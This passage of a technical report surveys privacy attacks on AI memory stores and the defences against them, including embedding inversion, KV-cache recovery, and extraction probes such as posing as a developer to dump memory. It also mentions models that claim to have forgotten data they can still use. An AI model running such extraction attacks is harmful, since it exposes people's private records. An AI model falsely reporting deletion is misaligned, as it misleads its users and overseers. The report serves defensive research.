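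Unfamiliar subject matter lowers the rate further. Seputis and Langerak measured a BLEU score of 8.6 on biomedical texts of about 127 tokens, while Morris and colleagues had reported 22.8. BLEU counts matching short word sequences, and a perfect copy scores 100. Short questions from Quora scored about 95 in both studies.

All of these tests used text much shorter than Ms Calloway's 530-token letter, which would have a single embedding. The trend suggests that an attacker would recover the letter's subject and some of its words. But assistants also store short notes, and a sentence such as "Calloway: epilepsy, medication changed March 2026" is short enough for vec2text to work well on.

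Her phone number is a harder target, since its digits have no meaning that would help the networks reconstruct them. The closest evidence is a test on leaked passwords, each embedded separately. One of the two vec2text versions recovered 36% of the easy passwords, such as "sandy13", and 4% of the hard ones, while the other version recovered no passwords.

### Commercial encoders in November 2026

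Elaasar and Lopes trained vec2text for two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and for GTR-base. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, 800 of each type. The table shows the percentage of texts that vec2text rebuilt exactly, ignoring capitalization and stray spaces.

| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
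| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| General instructions, paraphrased | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not medical records. Many follow a pattern such as "What are the symptoms of...", which may have made them easier to reconstruct. Elaasar and Lopes did not count how often names or numbers were recovered, so the 47.4% doesn't measure how often a patient's identity would leak.

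In other respects, the figures probably understate the danger. The attack made at most five corrections and used no beam search, which probably helps explain why far fewer texts embedded with GTR-base were recovered exactly than in 2023. An attacker who made more corrections and used beam search could expect more exact matches. Elaasar and Lopes inverted only full-length embeddings, so their results don't show how well shorter ones, such as the 256-number embeddings in OpenAI's file-search tool, would resist the attack.

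### What an attacker needs

Training vec2text for text-embedding-3-small took about 62 hours on five graphics processors. The attacker also needs millions of texts with their embeddings, but anyone with an account can produce these by sending public texts to the encoder.

Other methods need less. Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, compare six of them:

- Vec2text and an earlier method, GEIA, need query access to the encoder and a large collection of texts with their embeddings. GEIA writes the sentence in a single pass, without corrections.
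- ALGEN makes do with a small number of leaked embeddings and query access. It learns how to translate the victim's embeddings into those of an encoder the attacker already controls.
- TEIA needs no access to the encoder, only a small leaked set of texts with their embeddings, from which it trains an imitation.
- ZSInvert and Zero2Text need neither training nor leaked pairs. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker keeps those whose embeddings come closest to the stolen one.

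All six therefore need either query access to the encoder or some leaked pairs. An attacker with leaked pairs alone does much worse. On one set of sentences with OpenAI embeddings, TEIA scored 0.22 on ROUGE-L, which measures matching word order and gives a perfect copy a score of 1.

Stolen embeddings reveal which encoder a clinic used, even if the clinic keeps its choice secret. Liu and colleagues identified the right encoder among 13 public ones in all 26,000 of their tests, each time from the stored vectors of one page. Raelijohn and colleagues identified encoders without any stolen vectors. They sent queries to a search system, ran the same queries through candidate encoders and ruled out every candidate that returned a different set of documents. This requires a copy of the documents, so it works on public collections but not on the clinic's letters.

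Removing names before computing an embedding helps only if the encoder did not learn them in training. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues, 2025) reproduced GEIA's results to within one or two percentage points, then tested the attack on sentences with the names masked. The encoders had seen the original sentences in training, and the embeddings of the masked versions still leaked some of the missing information. A general-purpose encoder has never seen Ms Calloway's letter, but a clinic that trained its own encoder on its letters would run this risk.

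### One vector for a text or one for every token

Some search engines treat a page as an image and store one vector for each small patch, about 1,200 per page. Liu and colleagues trained an image generator to redraw pages from these vectors. The redrawn pages contained 47% of the original words, compared with 23% for the most similar page in the training data. In one statistical table, 59 of 60 numbers were right.

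When Liu and colleagues merged the vectors in groups of three, the attack recovered under 8% of the words, while search kept 99% of its quality. They had no attack that worked on merged vectors, though a better one may exist. The choice of encoder also mattered, since the attack recovered only 8% of the words from another search model's unmerged vectors.

As a language model processes a text, it computes a vector called a hidden state for each token in each of its layers. *Rep2Text* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2025) tried to rebuild a text from only one of these, the state at the last token, which has to summarise everything before it. It recovered about half the tokens of 16-token Wikipedia passages. Word overlap with the original fell from 0.60 for 8-token texts to 0.36 for 64-token texts, but the topic survived much better.

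On short patient summaries, the method often recovered the general content but got details wrong, and in one case it produced an implausible body mass index. A thief could learn from such a reconstruction that Ms Calloway has seizures but be misled about her medication.

An attacker who has the hidden states of all tokens can recover the entire text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) describes an attack on GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, that uses its last-layer states and known parameters. GPT-2 reads from left to right, so the state at position t depends only on the first t tokens, and the attacker can recover one token at a time. With the earlier tokens fixed, the attack adjusts a trial vector until the model produces the stolen state, then tests the real tokens nearest to that vector.

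Rebuilding text from cached states is much easier than from a single embedding because the search is smaller. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 530-token letter has 100,000⁵³⁰ possible versions. A thief who can check each position separately needs at most 530 × 100,000 = 53 million trials. A single vector for the whole letter doesn't allow this check, because every token affects the same numbers.

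Słowikowski and Majewski exactly recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts when they considered the 2,000 nearest tokens at each position. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps, they recovered 97.5%. An existing program, SIPIT, recovered all 100 prompts they tried it on, at 0.65 seconds per token. Its developers had proved that, under mild conditions, two different texts never produce the same sequence of last-layer states in a model of this kind, so the states determine the text.

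Most of the errors concerned common words such as "the" and "of", whose vectors lie close together. Names, technical terms and digits were easier to recover, which is bad for privacy because words such as "Calloway" and "epilepsy" reveal more than "the". The attacker can also check the recovered tokens by feeding them back into the model, since correct tokens reproduce the stolen states almost perfectly and a wrong one causes an unmistakable jump in the error.

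### Three attacks on the KV cache

A KV cache also has an entry for every token, and a service may keep it for hours or move it between machines. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who has the cache and the model's parameters, such as a cloud provider whose customers expect it not to see their data. They tested three attacks on 1,000 real chatbot conversations and scored how close the recovered text was in meaning to the original. A score of 1 means a match, and unrelated text scores below about 0.1.

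The inversion attack uses algebra. In the first layer, the model computes the value vector v of a token by multiplying the token's own vector x by a fixed matrix W, so the attacker can undo the step:

v = xW, hence x = vW⁻¹

The attack worked perfectly on the shallower layers of the older model LLaMA-7B, but it failed on the deeper layers of every model. It also failed on nearly all the models that compress their keys and values, as most newer ones do, because the matrix W that produces them is not square and so has no inverse.

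The collision attack recovers text by guessing each token in turn, without computing an inverse. At each position, the attacker runs the model on candidate tokens, starting with the most probable, and compares the resulting cache entries with the stolen one. The correct token's entry is much closer than the others. The basic attack scored between 0.45 and 0.92, because one wrong token disrupts the search for later tokens. When Luo and colleagues first ran known texts through the model to learn how close a true match should be, the scores rose to at least 0.98 on all five models whose exact parameters they used. The attack worked with the cache of any single layer.

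In the injection attack, the attacker loads the stolen cache into the model and adds the instruction "Repeat the previous content". The average score was only 0.58, but the attack takes a single run and can still work when the system has discarded part of the cache to save space, though it needs entries from all layers.

Rebuilding text from a stolen cache depends on having the right model's parameters. Luo and colleagues attacked a fine-tuned model using only the parameters of the public model it came from, and the improved collision attack still scored 0.89 on the first layer. With the parameters of a different model, it failed completely. A thief would therefore have great difficulty reading a cache stolen from a company that keeps its model secret, though the company itself could read it easily. If the model is openly published, the thief can download the parameters.

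A learned prefix can also be stored in the KV cache, but its entries don't correspond to tokens of the document, so an attacker can't rebuild the text by searching for the token that matches each entry.

### Protecting stored embeddings

The simplest defence adds random noise to each embedding. If ε is a list of random numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, the system stores

φ(x) + λε

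and chooses λ large enough to confuse the attacker but small enough for search to work. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, compared noise at λ = 0.01 with a defence of their own, SHAQ, which stores decoy queries. For each document, a language model writes a range of questions that the document could answer. The system stores the embeddings of ten of them, in random order, in place of the document's own embedding. A separate list records which document each decoy belongs to.

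The table gives the lowest and highest results across ten collections of texts, with each text cut to 32 tokens. Word overlap compares the original document with the text that vec2text recovered, and search quality is a standard score between 0 and 1.

| Defence | Word overlap with the original | Change in search quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 to 0.98 | none |
| Noise | 0.36 to 0.44 | −0.013 to +0.008 |
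| Decoy queries | 0.21 to 0.33 | −0.075 to +0.038 |

Decoy queries let the attacker recover fewer of the original words but harmed search more on some collections. When the attacker knew about the defence and combined several decoys for the same document, the average overlap rose from 0.27 to 0.34.

Facts can still leak when word overlap is low, because the decoys have to describe the document for searches to find it. A decoy for the clinic letter might be "Ines Calloway epilepsy medication change", and a thief who inverted its embedding would learn the diagnosis without recovering any sentence of the letter. The defence reduces verbatim leakage, but Feng and colleagues did not measure factual leakage.

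The results for noise also assume that the attacker ignores it. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attack that trains one network to remove the noise, then trains the inverter and corrector on the cleaned embeddings. A fair test of any noise level would need to include such an attack.

Rounding embeddings may reduce leaks with less harm to search than adding noise. Seputis and Langerak stored each number in 8 bits, which removes fine differences that vec2text relies on but that matter little for search. On one collection, the BLEU score of the recovered texts fell from 59.1 to 19.0 with no change in search quality, which changed by at most 0.005 on the other four collections. They did not retrain the attack on rounded embeddings, so an attacker who did might recover more of the text.

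Multiplying all embeddings by a secret number gives no protection. Feng and colleagues point out that an attacker can cancel out the number by rescaling every stolen embedding to length 1.

### Protecting caches

Adding noise is a poor defense for a KV cache, because the model has to compute with the noisy numbers. When Luo and colleagues added noise to the cache of LLaMA-3.1-8B, the model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 0.668 to 0.283. On SQuAD, a reading test whose answers are in the text provided, it fell from 0.708 to 0.026. With the same amount of noise, the improved collision attack still scored at least 0.94 on the deeper layers of two other models, and more noise made the models useless.

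Encryption doesn't affect accuracy, because decryption restores the exact numbers. Luo and colleagues measured a delay of about 3.0 seconds per gigabyte of cache for AES, the standard method, compared with 3.4 seconds to compute the cache. They didn't use specialised GPU code, so a better implementation could be faster. At the measured speed, a service that still has the text would save little time by encrypting the cache rather than deleting and recomputing it. Encryption also only protects against people who don't have the key, and the server needs the key whenever it uses the cache. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, would avoid this exposure but is far too slow for current models.

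Luo and colleagues therefore designed KV-Cloak, which disguises the cache with secret matrices. It divides the cache into blocks of, for example, 16 tokens and replaces each block K with

K′ = SP(K + A)M

S and M are secret matrices that mix the rows and columns. P puts the rows in a new random order for each block, and A adds a secret marker that lets the server recover that order. The order of the rows within a block does not affect the model's calculations. With KV-Cloak, all three attacks produced text no closer to the original than random text, and MMLU scores did not change. KV-Cloak added a delay of 0.015 seconds per gigabyte, about 1/200 of the delay that AES adds.

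Its security depends largely on the random order of the rows. A block of 16 rows can be ordered in 16!, or about 21 trillion, ways, too many for an attacker to try while also solving for the secret matrices. *When Shuffling Fails*, published in November 2026, describes a way to get around this protection.

The attack in *When Shuffling Fails* (2026) starts with a prompt that repeats one token. In the first layer, this gives every row of a block the same value vector, so reordering the rows changes nothing. Luo and colleagues added the marker partly to prevent this, but it occupies a single row, which leaves only 16 distinguishable arrangements, one for each possible position of that row.

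The attacker learns enough about the secret matrices from such blocks to recover tokens from other people's protected caches. The attack ran against the official KV-Cloak code on eleven models with up to 32 billion parameters, and two other defences based on shuffling have the same weakness. The attacker must be able to submit a prompt and read the protected cache it produces, which a dishonest provider can do. A thief who has just an old backup can do this only if they used the service before the backup was made.

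## Does storing a summary instead of the full text reduce leakage?

Storing summaries makes random codes harder to extract but does little to protect a document's main facts. Summarizing is the simplest form of compression, and its effect is easy to check because anyone can read the summary and see what the model left out. Omitted information can't leak from the summary, but everything else is as readable as it was in the original.

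A summary can reduce leakage only if it replaces the stored text. Zeng and colleagues summarised passages only after retrieving them and told the model to keep whatever was relevant to the question. When an attacker asked the question, the summary could keep the details the attacker wanted. On the Enron emails, targeted questions extracted more personal details with summarisation than without it.

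### Secret codes in 500 chat histories

*Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared assistants that stored full messages with assistants that stored summaries. The researchers planted three canaries in each of 500 chat histories from LongMemEval, a public test of long-term memory. Each canary was a sentence such as "my private session token is XQ7-VIOLET-3829", added to a user message unrelated to the test questions. About 5.6 billion such codes are possible, which practically rules out a lucky guess.

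After each chat session, the system saved one of three things to memory: the user's full messages, a list of key personal facts, or a one-sentence summary of the session. For each question, it retrieved one, three or six saved items.

The attacker could only ask questions. In one probe, the attacker asked for the code directly, in another they asked what the assistant remembered about the user, and in a third they posed as a developer and requested a dump of the memory. The extraction rate is the share of canaries that the assistant reproduced exactly. Useful recall is the share of ordinary questions about the user that it answered correctly. An answer counted as correct if its embedding was close to the expected answer's or if it contained all the important words.

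The table gives averages over the three retrieval settings. The Llama figures come from 100 of the histories.

| Model | Extraction, full messages | Extraction, key facts | Extraction, one sentence | Recall, full messages | Recall, key facts | Recall, one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
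| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

Key-fact summaries reduced extraction by about 60% with Gemma and GPT-4o-mini, while reducing recall by only five percentage points. On LoCoMo, a second collection of long conversations, they reduced extraction with Gemma from 0.82 to 0.30.

One-sentence summaries nearly eliminated extraction with GPT-4o-mini but made little further difference with Gemma. GPT-4o-mini apparently left the code out of these summaries, whereas Gemma often included it. A developer therefore can't rely on a length limit to remove a secret without checking that model's summaries.

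When memory held full messages, retrieving more of them helped both the user and the attacker. As the number retrieved rose from one to six, Gemma's recall rose from 0.46 to 0.66 and extraction from 0.47 to about 0.90. With summaries, extraction on LongMemEval hardly changed, because retrieving more summaries can't reveal a code that none of them contains. On the longer LoCoMo histories, however, extraction from key facts rose from 0.20 to 0.34 as the system retrieved more of them.

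GPT-4o-mini refused the fake developer's request regardless of what was in memory, but when the memory held full messages, it revealed most of the codes to an attacker who asked directly. The summaries reduced leakage by leaving codes out, which works even when a model's refusal training fails.

### Diagnoses survive where codes do not

The random codes made the experiment easy to score, but they also favoured the summaries. A session token has nothing to do with the rest of a conversation, so a model asked for the key facts is likely to omit it, whereas it would usually list a diagnosis first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real users care about facts that can be reworded, and that a search for exact strings can't detect the reworded versions.

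In their tests, summaries lowered recall mainly for facts that had to be exact. Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked individual facts in the answers. Gemma's recall of facts that could be reworded was 0.44 with full messages and 0.43 with summaries. Its recall of facts that had to be exact fell from 0.40 with full messages to 0.37 with key facts and 0.32 with one sentence. These were the facts that users' questions depended on, and an attacker could have asked the same questions.

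A key-fact summary of the clinic letter might read: "Ines Calloway has temporal lobe epilepsy. She recently had two seizures and started a different medication." An exact-match test for the phone number, 202-555-0143, finds no leak because the summary omits it. But a receptionist who asks about Ms Calloway still learns about her diagnosis, her seizures and her change of medication, and the family doctor can no longer look up the number that the neurologist asked the practice to ring.

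Shortening the summary to "Calloway: epilepsy, medication changed March 2026" doesn't help, because it still links her name to the diagnosis. Leaving out the diagnosis would protect her, but then the nurse couldn't find her when searching for epilepsy patients.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested meaningful secrets of this kind in *MemCut*. They invented 456 secrets, such as a company hiring a firm that belongs to its finance chief's wife, and hid them in conversations lasting one to three months. For each secret, they gave a language model a multiple-choice question and everything in memory that came from the relevant messages. The model could decline to answer, and they counted a secret as recovered only if the model chose correctly with the options in both orders.

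Summarising gave these secrets only slight protection. When given the right records, the models recovered every secret from full text and 94.5% to 98.0% of them, depending on the model, from LightMem. LightMem is a memory system that keeps only summaries. When the models had to rely on the system's own search, they recovered 82.5% to 89.0% from LightMem and 90.8% to 95.0% from a store of individual full messages.

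Language models often keep even codes when they summarize a conversation, if the codes are part of something worth remembering. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, planted messages in which a user mentioned details such as a new door code and the invented name of a building manager. They asked small language models for a summary of each session and up to eight facts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, copied the exact secret into memory in 14 of 35 cases. A 7-billion-parameter model from the same family did so in 60 of 71 cases, and Llama 3.2 3B in 10 of 11.

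These rates are mostly far higher than Chen and colleagues' 24% to 29% for key facts. The experiments used different models and prompts, and a door code is a more natural thing for an assistant to remember than a session token. When Ameur and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model write facts from four messages at a time instead of a whole session, it copied 68 of the 71 secrets. Answers to ordinary questions based on this more complete memory were also better, with an F1 score of 31.8 instead of 27.8.

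### Deleting the original but not the summary

A summary is also a second copy, and deleting the original leaves it in place. Chen and colleagues tested this with 50 chat histories, storing both the original messages and their summaries. The attacker could recover 21% of the codes from Gemma's key-fact summaries, both before and after the researchers removed the codes from only the original messages. With GPT-4o-mini, 22% were still recoverable after the deletion.

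They then tried regenerating the summaries from the cleaned messages, removing the code from every stored copy, and replacing it with "[REDACTED]". All three brought recovery to zero. Reaching every copy mattered more than the method, at least for a code that a program can find by exact search.

*Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that a request to forget changes nothing in most of the memory systems it tested. A basic RAG system stores the request as another message. Ohrimenko (2026), in *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind*, found that language models may claim to have forgotten something they can still use. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), researchers mostly use "forgetting" to mean gradually lowering the priority of old records in searches, which leaves those records in the store.

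Ameur and colleagues found further copies in mem0, an open-source memory system. They gave it six messages containing three secrets, then used its delete function on every memory about those subjects. No remaining memory mentioned a secret, so someone asking the system questions would not find one. But all three secrets were still in the files on disk, partly because mem0 keeps a history of deleted memories, and anyone who stole those files could recover them.

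Their own system, Linera, encrypts each summary with a key that depends on the keys of everything the model was given when writing it. To delete a message, Linera destroys its key, which also makes every summary that might contain information from it unreadable, including copies in backups. In the test with 71 secrets, when only the original messages' keys were destroyed, a thief with all files and current keys found traces of 67 secrets, 60 of them word for word. With Linera, the thief found no traces of any secret.

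The price is that Linera also destroys summaries that never mentioned the secret. If a model saw f messages when writing a summary, directly or through earlier summaries, and users delete a random share p of all messages, the summary survives with a probability of about

(1 − p)^f

With p = 1%, about 96% of summaries survive when f = 4, but only about 22% survive when f = 150. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages destroyed 3.8% of the summaries written from four messages at a time and 73.0% of those written from whole sessions. Rewriting the lost summaries from the surviving messages restored the quality of the system's answers, but the system had to keep those messages to do this.

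Meaningful facts are harder to delete than codes because other records may imply them. If the clinic deletes the neurologist's letter and its summary, a prescription for an anti-seizure drug and a note about driving restrictions could still point to epilepsy. Zhang and colleagues first deleted the messages that stated each secret, along with everything derived from them. A language model then chose ten more messages to delete out of twenty that the system's search had found. Even then, between 39% and 76% of the secrets remained recoverable across five memory designs and four models. LightMem left 39% to 43% recoverable, about the same as the store of individual full messages, which left 41% to 46%.

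### Replacing identifying details

Another approach keeps the document but removes the details that identify a person. The clinic letter would then describe "a patient" with temporal lobe epilepsy and contain no phone number. This protects Ms Calloway from someone who knows nothing else about her, but a colleague who knows she saw the neurologist on 14 March might still recognise her from the date and the seizures.

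Replacing every sensitive detail harms search, so Zhu, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Entities are Created Equal*, developed a selective method called TRIP-RAG. A program first finds names, ages, drugs and similar details. It then gives each one a score:

score = (privacy risk removed) − 0.5 × (relevance to the topic) − 0.4 × (change in meaning)

TRIP-RAG replaces a detail with a general description if the score exceeds a threshold. In one medical dialogue, "32 year old male" became "a certain age a gender", but the drug names stayed.

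On the HealthCareMagic dialogues, an extraction attack revealed 23% of the private details in the original text and 17% after TRIP-RAG. On the Enron emails, the rate fell from 63% to 33%. The actual leakage may be higher, because Zhu and colleagues counted only the sensitive details that a program found, and it missed some in unusual positions.

Searching the TRIP-RAG version of the medical dialogues returned the same top document as searching the originals for 61% to 72% of questions, depending on the embedding model. The share was 42% to 43% when Zhu and colleagues replaced every detail they had found. The nurse in the clinic would notice the loss as soon as she searched for Ms Calloway by name.

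### Storing synthetic documents

A system can also store newly written documents that resemble the originals. *Mitigating the Privacy Issues in Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) via Pure Synthetic Data* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called SAGE. One model extracts information under headings such as symptoms and treatment, and another writes a new dialogue from it. A third compares the new text with the original and requests changes until it finds no private information.

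With 250 targeted questions to GPT-3.5, an attacker extracted 75 medical dialogues when the store held the original text. The count fell to 42 with simple paraphrases, 12 with SAGE's first rewrite and zero with its final version. But an extraction counted only if the answer copied at least ten tokens in a row from the original dialogue, so the zero does not rule out answers that leaked facts in different words.

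The medical questions also can't show whether the synthetic dialogues lost important information, because even the original dialogues barely improved the answers. Answers based on the originals had a ROUGE-L score of 0.079, compared with 0.077 for answers without any documents. SAGE also searches the original documents before substituting the synthetic ones, so a stolen search index could still expose information from the originals.

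*Differentially Private Synthetic Text Generation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Mori, Kakizaki and colleagues, 2025) combines synthetic text with differential privacy, which limits how much any single document can affect the result. The method, DP-SynRAG, groups documents that share keywords. A language model then writes one new text for each group, choosing every token from the combined predictions for all documents in the group. The method caps each document's contribution, so a name that appears in only one document has little influence on the new text.

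The test of DP-SynRAG used artificial medical records with 100 invented diseases and three small language models. The attacker asked who had each disease. Over 100 questions, ordinary RAG revealed patients' full names 81 to 90 times, depending on the model, and DP-SynRAG about once. The system's intended task was to name the right disease from a patient's symptoms, using other patients' records. Its accuracy was 85% to 87% with the original records and 61% to 67% with DP-SynRAG.

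Most of what remained was about common diseases. One of the models was right less than 1% of the time about diseases mentioned in 30 or fewer records. Mori and colleagues consider this unavoidable because a system that answered reliably about a rare disease would reveal that someone in the records had it. The clinic could use such a store to learn how its epilepsy patients usually respond to a drug, but not which drug Ms Calloway takes.

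## How is a document turned into learned parameters?

Unlike a summary or a synthetic document, a parametric memory contains no readable text. Developers can train its parameters separately for each document or have a second network compute them. Both methods often use context distillation, which trains a model to answer without the document as it would if it had the document. A computer has to process the document first, so the privacy of Ms Calloway's letter depends partly on whose computer that is, how often it processes the letter, and whether anyone keeps the original.

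### LoRA adapters and learned prefixes

Each layer of a transformer multiplies the vectors passing through it by several large weight matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W is an m by n matrix, B is m by r and A is r by n. Here r is called the rank, and the document adapters described below use ranks from 2 to 16. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A at rank 8 together contain 65,536. Because W doesn't change, a system can add the adapter for Ms Calloway's letter before a question about her and remove it afterwards.

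A learned prefix acts on attention, the step in which a transformer takes information from earlier tokens. For each new token, a layer computes a query vector and compares it with the keys of the tokens before it. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value enters the result. A learned prefix puts p extra pairs of keys and values in front of those for the question:

(k₁, v₁), …, (k_p, v_p), then the pairs for the question

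The model uses these pairs exactly as it would use the KV cache of p tokens of text.

### Fitting an adapter to questions about one document

Su and colleagues proposed parametric RAG in 2025. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Reasoning with Knowledge-Distilled Parametric Retrieval Augmented Generation*, describe how it works:

1. A language model writes questions and answers about a document. For the clinic letter, one question might be "Which condition does Ines Calloway have?", with the answer "Temporal lobe epilepsy".
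2. Training adjusts A and B until the model gives these answers without seeing the document.
3. The system stores the finished adapter.
4. When someone asks a question, a retriever selects the relevant documents. The system adds their adapters together, applies the sum to the model and passes it only the question.

An adapter made this way learns mainly what the training questions cover. If none of them mentions the phone number, the adapter probably won't learn it.

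Better questions produce better adapters. When Chen and colleagues had the large model DeepSeek-V3 write the questions, the average F1 score of parametric RAG with Llama 3 8B rose from 23.6 to 28.5. But a clinic that sent its letters to an outside service to have questions written would disclose the letters before the memory was created.

Preparing each new document took about 100 seconds with the 8-billion-parameter model. Adding adapters together also worked badly when an answer depended on several documents. On 100 such questions, parametric RAG had an F1 score of 11.8, compared with 34.6 for ordinary RAG.

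### Context distillation and Cartridges

A question paired with one correct answer tells a model little about how it would have answered with the document available. Context distillation gives it much more to learn from. The frozen model with the document in its input serves as the teacher, and the same model with an adapter or prefix instead of the document serves as the student. Training looks for the parameters Δ that minimise

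average over questions q of KL( p_θ(y | q, c) ‖ p_{θ+Δ}(y | q) )

Here c is the document, y is an answer and θ is the set of frozen parameters. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, and is zero when the two are identical.

This objective works against privacy. A student that reached zero loss on every possible question would answer exactly as if the letter were in its input, even when the receptionist asked for the diagnosis or told it to repeat the letter. Only imperfect training, or leaving some questions out of training, could protect the letter's contents.

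Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025), in *Cartridges*, use context distillation to train a learned prefix for a long text that people consult repeatedly, such as a patient's full medical record. They call the result a Cartridge and produce it as follows:

1. They cut the text into pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens and put one piece into the model's input.
2. The model writes a question or request about the piece, following one of five types of general instruction, such as asking for a summary. A second copy of the model, which also has the piece in its input, replies.
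3. They set the prefix to the real KV cache of the first p tokens of the text.
4. Training adjusts the keys and values until the student's probabilities match the teacher's at each token of these conversations.

Accuracy on LongHealth, a test about long patient records, was 55.3% when the prefix started as a real cache of the opening tokens, compared with 29.9% when it started as random numbers. But an attacker can rebuild text from such a cache. Training then changes the cache entries, and Eyuboglu and colleagues, who aimed to save computer memory, did not examine whether an attacker could still recover the opening.

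They had first tried a simpler method, training the prefix to predict each next token of the text. On company financial filings, the prefix memorised the text almost perfectly while using 107 times less memory than the ordinary KV cache. They abandoned this method because the model became poor at answering other kinds of questions. A learned prefix can therefore hold a long document nearly word for word, so a memory described only as "a learned prefix" might too.

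Cartridges trained on conversations matched the accuracy of a model with the text in its input and used 38.6 times less memory on average. Training one took about half an hour on eight H100 graphics processors. Prefixes also damaged the model's other abilities less than LoRA did. As Eyuboglu and colleagues increased the size of the LoRA adapters from 0.15 to 1.06 gigabytes, the model's score on the general-knowledge test MMLU fell from 54.7 to 45.3. With prefixes of similar sizes, it fell only to 54.3.

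### Memory of Amortized Contexts, step by step

Training parameters for every new letter would be too slow for a busy clinic. A hypernetwork avoids this, because developers train it once on many documents and it then produces the parameters for a new one in a single pass. MAC, the system whose developers suggested that compression might protect documents, works this way:

1. An encoder based on the language model T5 reads a document d_k of up to 512 tokens and outputs a fixed number of vectors, φ_k = g(d_k). The number is 24 for all but the smallest model, however short the document.
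2. The memory bank stores these vectors, which Tack and colleagues call a modulation.
3. When someone asks a question, a second T5 network turns the question into 24 vectors as well.
4. Four blocks of cross-attention merge the bank. The question's vectors act as queries, and the stored vectors of all documents act as keys and values, so documents that match the question contribute more. The result is a single set of 24 vectors, φ*.
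5. A linear layer expands φ* into keys and values for every layer of the frozen model, which answers from this prefix and the question.

Tack and colleagues train these networks together on documents with questions and answers. The training minimises −log p(y | q, φ*), which is small when the model gives a high probability to the correct answer y to question q. The encoder therefore learns to keep whatever helps answer the training questions. An encoder trained on questions about news might well discard a phone number that one trained on a clinic's own enquiries would be more likely to keep.

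Every answer in MAC can draw on the entire bank, because there is no retriever to pick out a few documents. An access check must remove forbidden entries before the merging step, because φ* may mix information from any entry that remains. When Tack and colleagues gave the merging network the right document and five random ones, it concentrated on the right one, but it also used the other five when they resembled the question. The answer to a question about Ms Calloway might therefore also draw on the letters of other epilepsy patients.

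The bank grows with every document. Tack and colleagues tried limiting it to 1,250 entries for 1,665 documents and found that averaging the two most similar entries preserved accuracy well. Averaging can therefore combine two patients' letters into one entry.

*MEMORILLA* (Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar merging step but stores only an ordinary embedding of each chunk. For each question, its network combines all the embeddings into 16 vectors for a frozen model. Because it stores the same embeddings as a RAG index, the inversion attacks on stolen embeddings apply to it directly.

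### Doc-to-LoRA

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, apply context distillation to a hypernetwork H, which they train to minimise

average over documents c and questions q of KL( p_θ(y | q, c) ‖ p_{θ+H(c)}(y | q) )

This training adjusts the hypernetwork that produces adapters for all documents, rather than adjusting one document's adapter as ordinary distillation does. The training set contained about 3.2 million passages, mostly from educational web pages. Once trained, the hypernetwork can produce an adapter for a new document without further training. The frozen model reads the document, and the hypernetwork turns the hidden states from each layer into matrices A and B of rank 8.

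For a long document, the hypernetwork makes one adapter for each chunk of up to 8,000 tokens and places them side by side:

B = [B⁽¹⁾ … B⁽ᴷ⁾], with A⁽¹⁾ to A⁽ᴷ⁾ stacked in the same order, so that BA = B⁽¹⁾A⁽¹⁾ + … + B⁽ᴷ⁾A⁽ᴷ⁾

The combined adapter for K chunks has rank 8K, so it grows with the document. The clinic letter fits into one chunk and would get a single adapter of rank 8.

Charakorn and colleagues hid a sentence such as "The special magic number is 0042" in unrelated text and trained a version of the hypernetwork to preserve the number. The training texts had at most 256 tokens, yet the model recalled the number almost perfectly from adapters made from texts of up to 40,000 tokens. The experiment shows that one-pass compression can keep an exact code when training rewards it. However, this hypernetwork had only one task, and Ms Calloway's ten-digit phone number would be harder to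 store than a four-digit code.

Producing an adapter took less than a second, compared with more than 100 seconds for ordinary distillation with generated questions. However, the hypernetwork seems to have learned to treat every question as being about the document. When Charakorn and colleagues made the adapter from an unrelated book chapter, the model scored 0.126 on general questions, compared with 0.175 when the chapter was in its input as text. A system with thousands of adapters therefore needs a way to choose the right one.

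Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management*. It stores a separately distilled adapter for each document, along with an embedding of the document's text. For each question, it finds the adapters whose embeddings are closest, tries each briefly, and uses the model's uncertainty about its first token to help choose one. Earlier methods wrote all documents into a single adapter, one after another, which made the model forget almost everything. On the reading test SQuAD, these methods had F1 scores below 2 with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with about 47 for separate adapters. But someone who steals the stored adapters and embeddings can try to recover the documents' text from the embeddings without attacking the adapters.

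### DistilledPRAG and the cloud server

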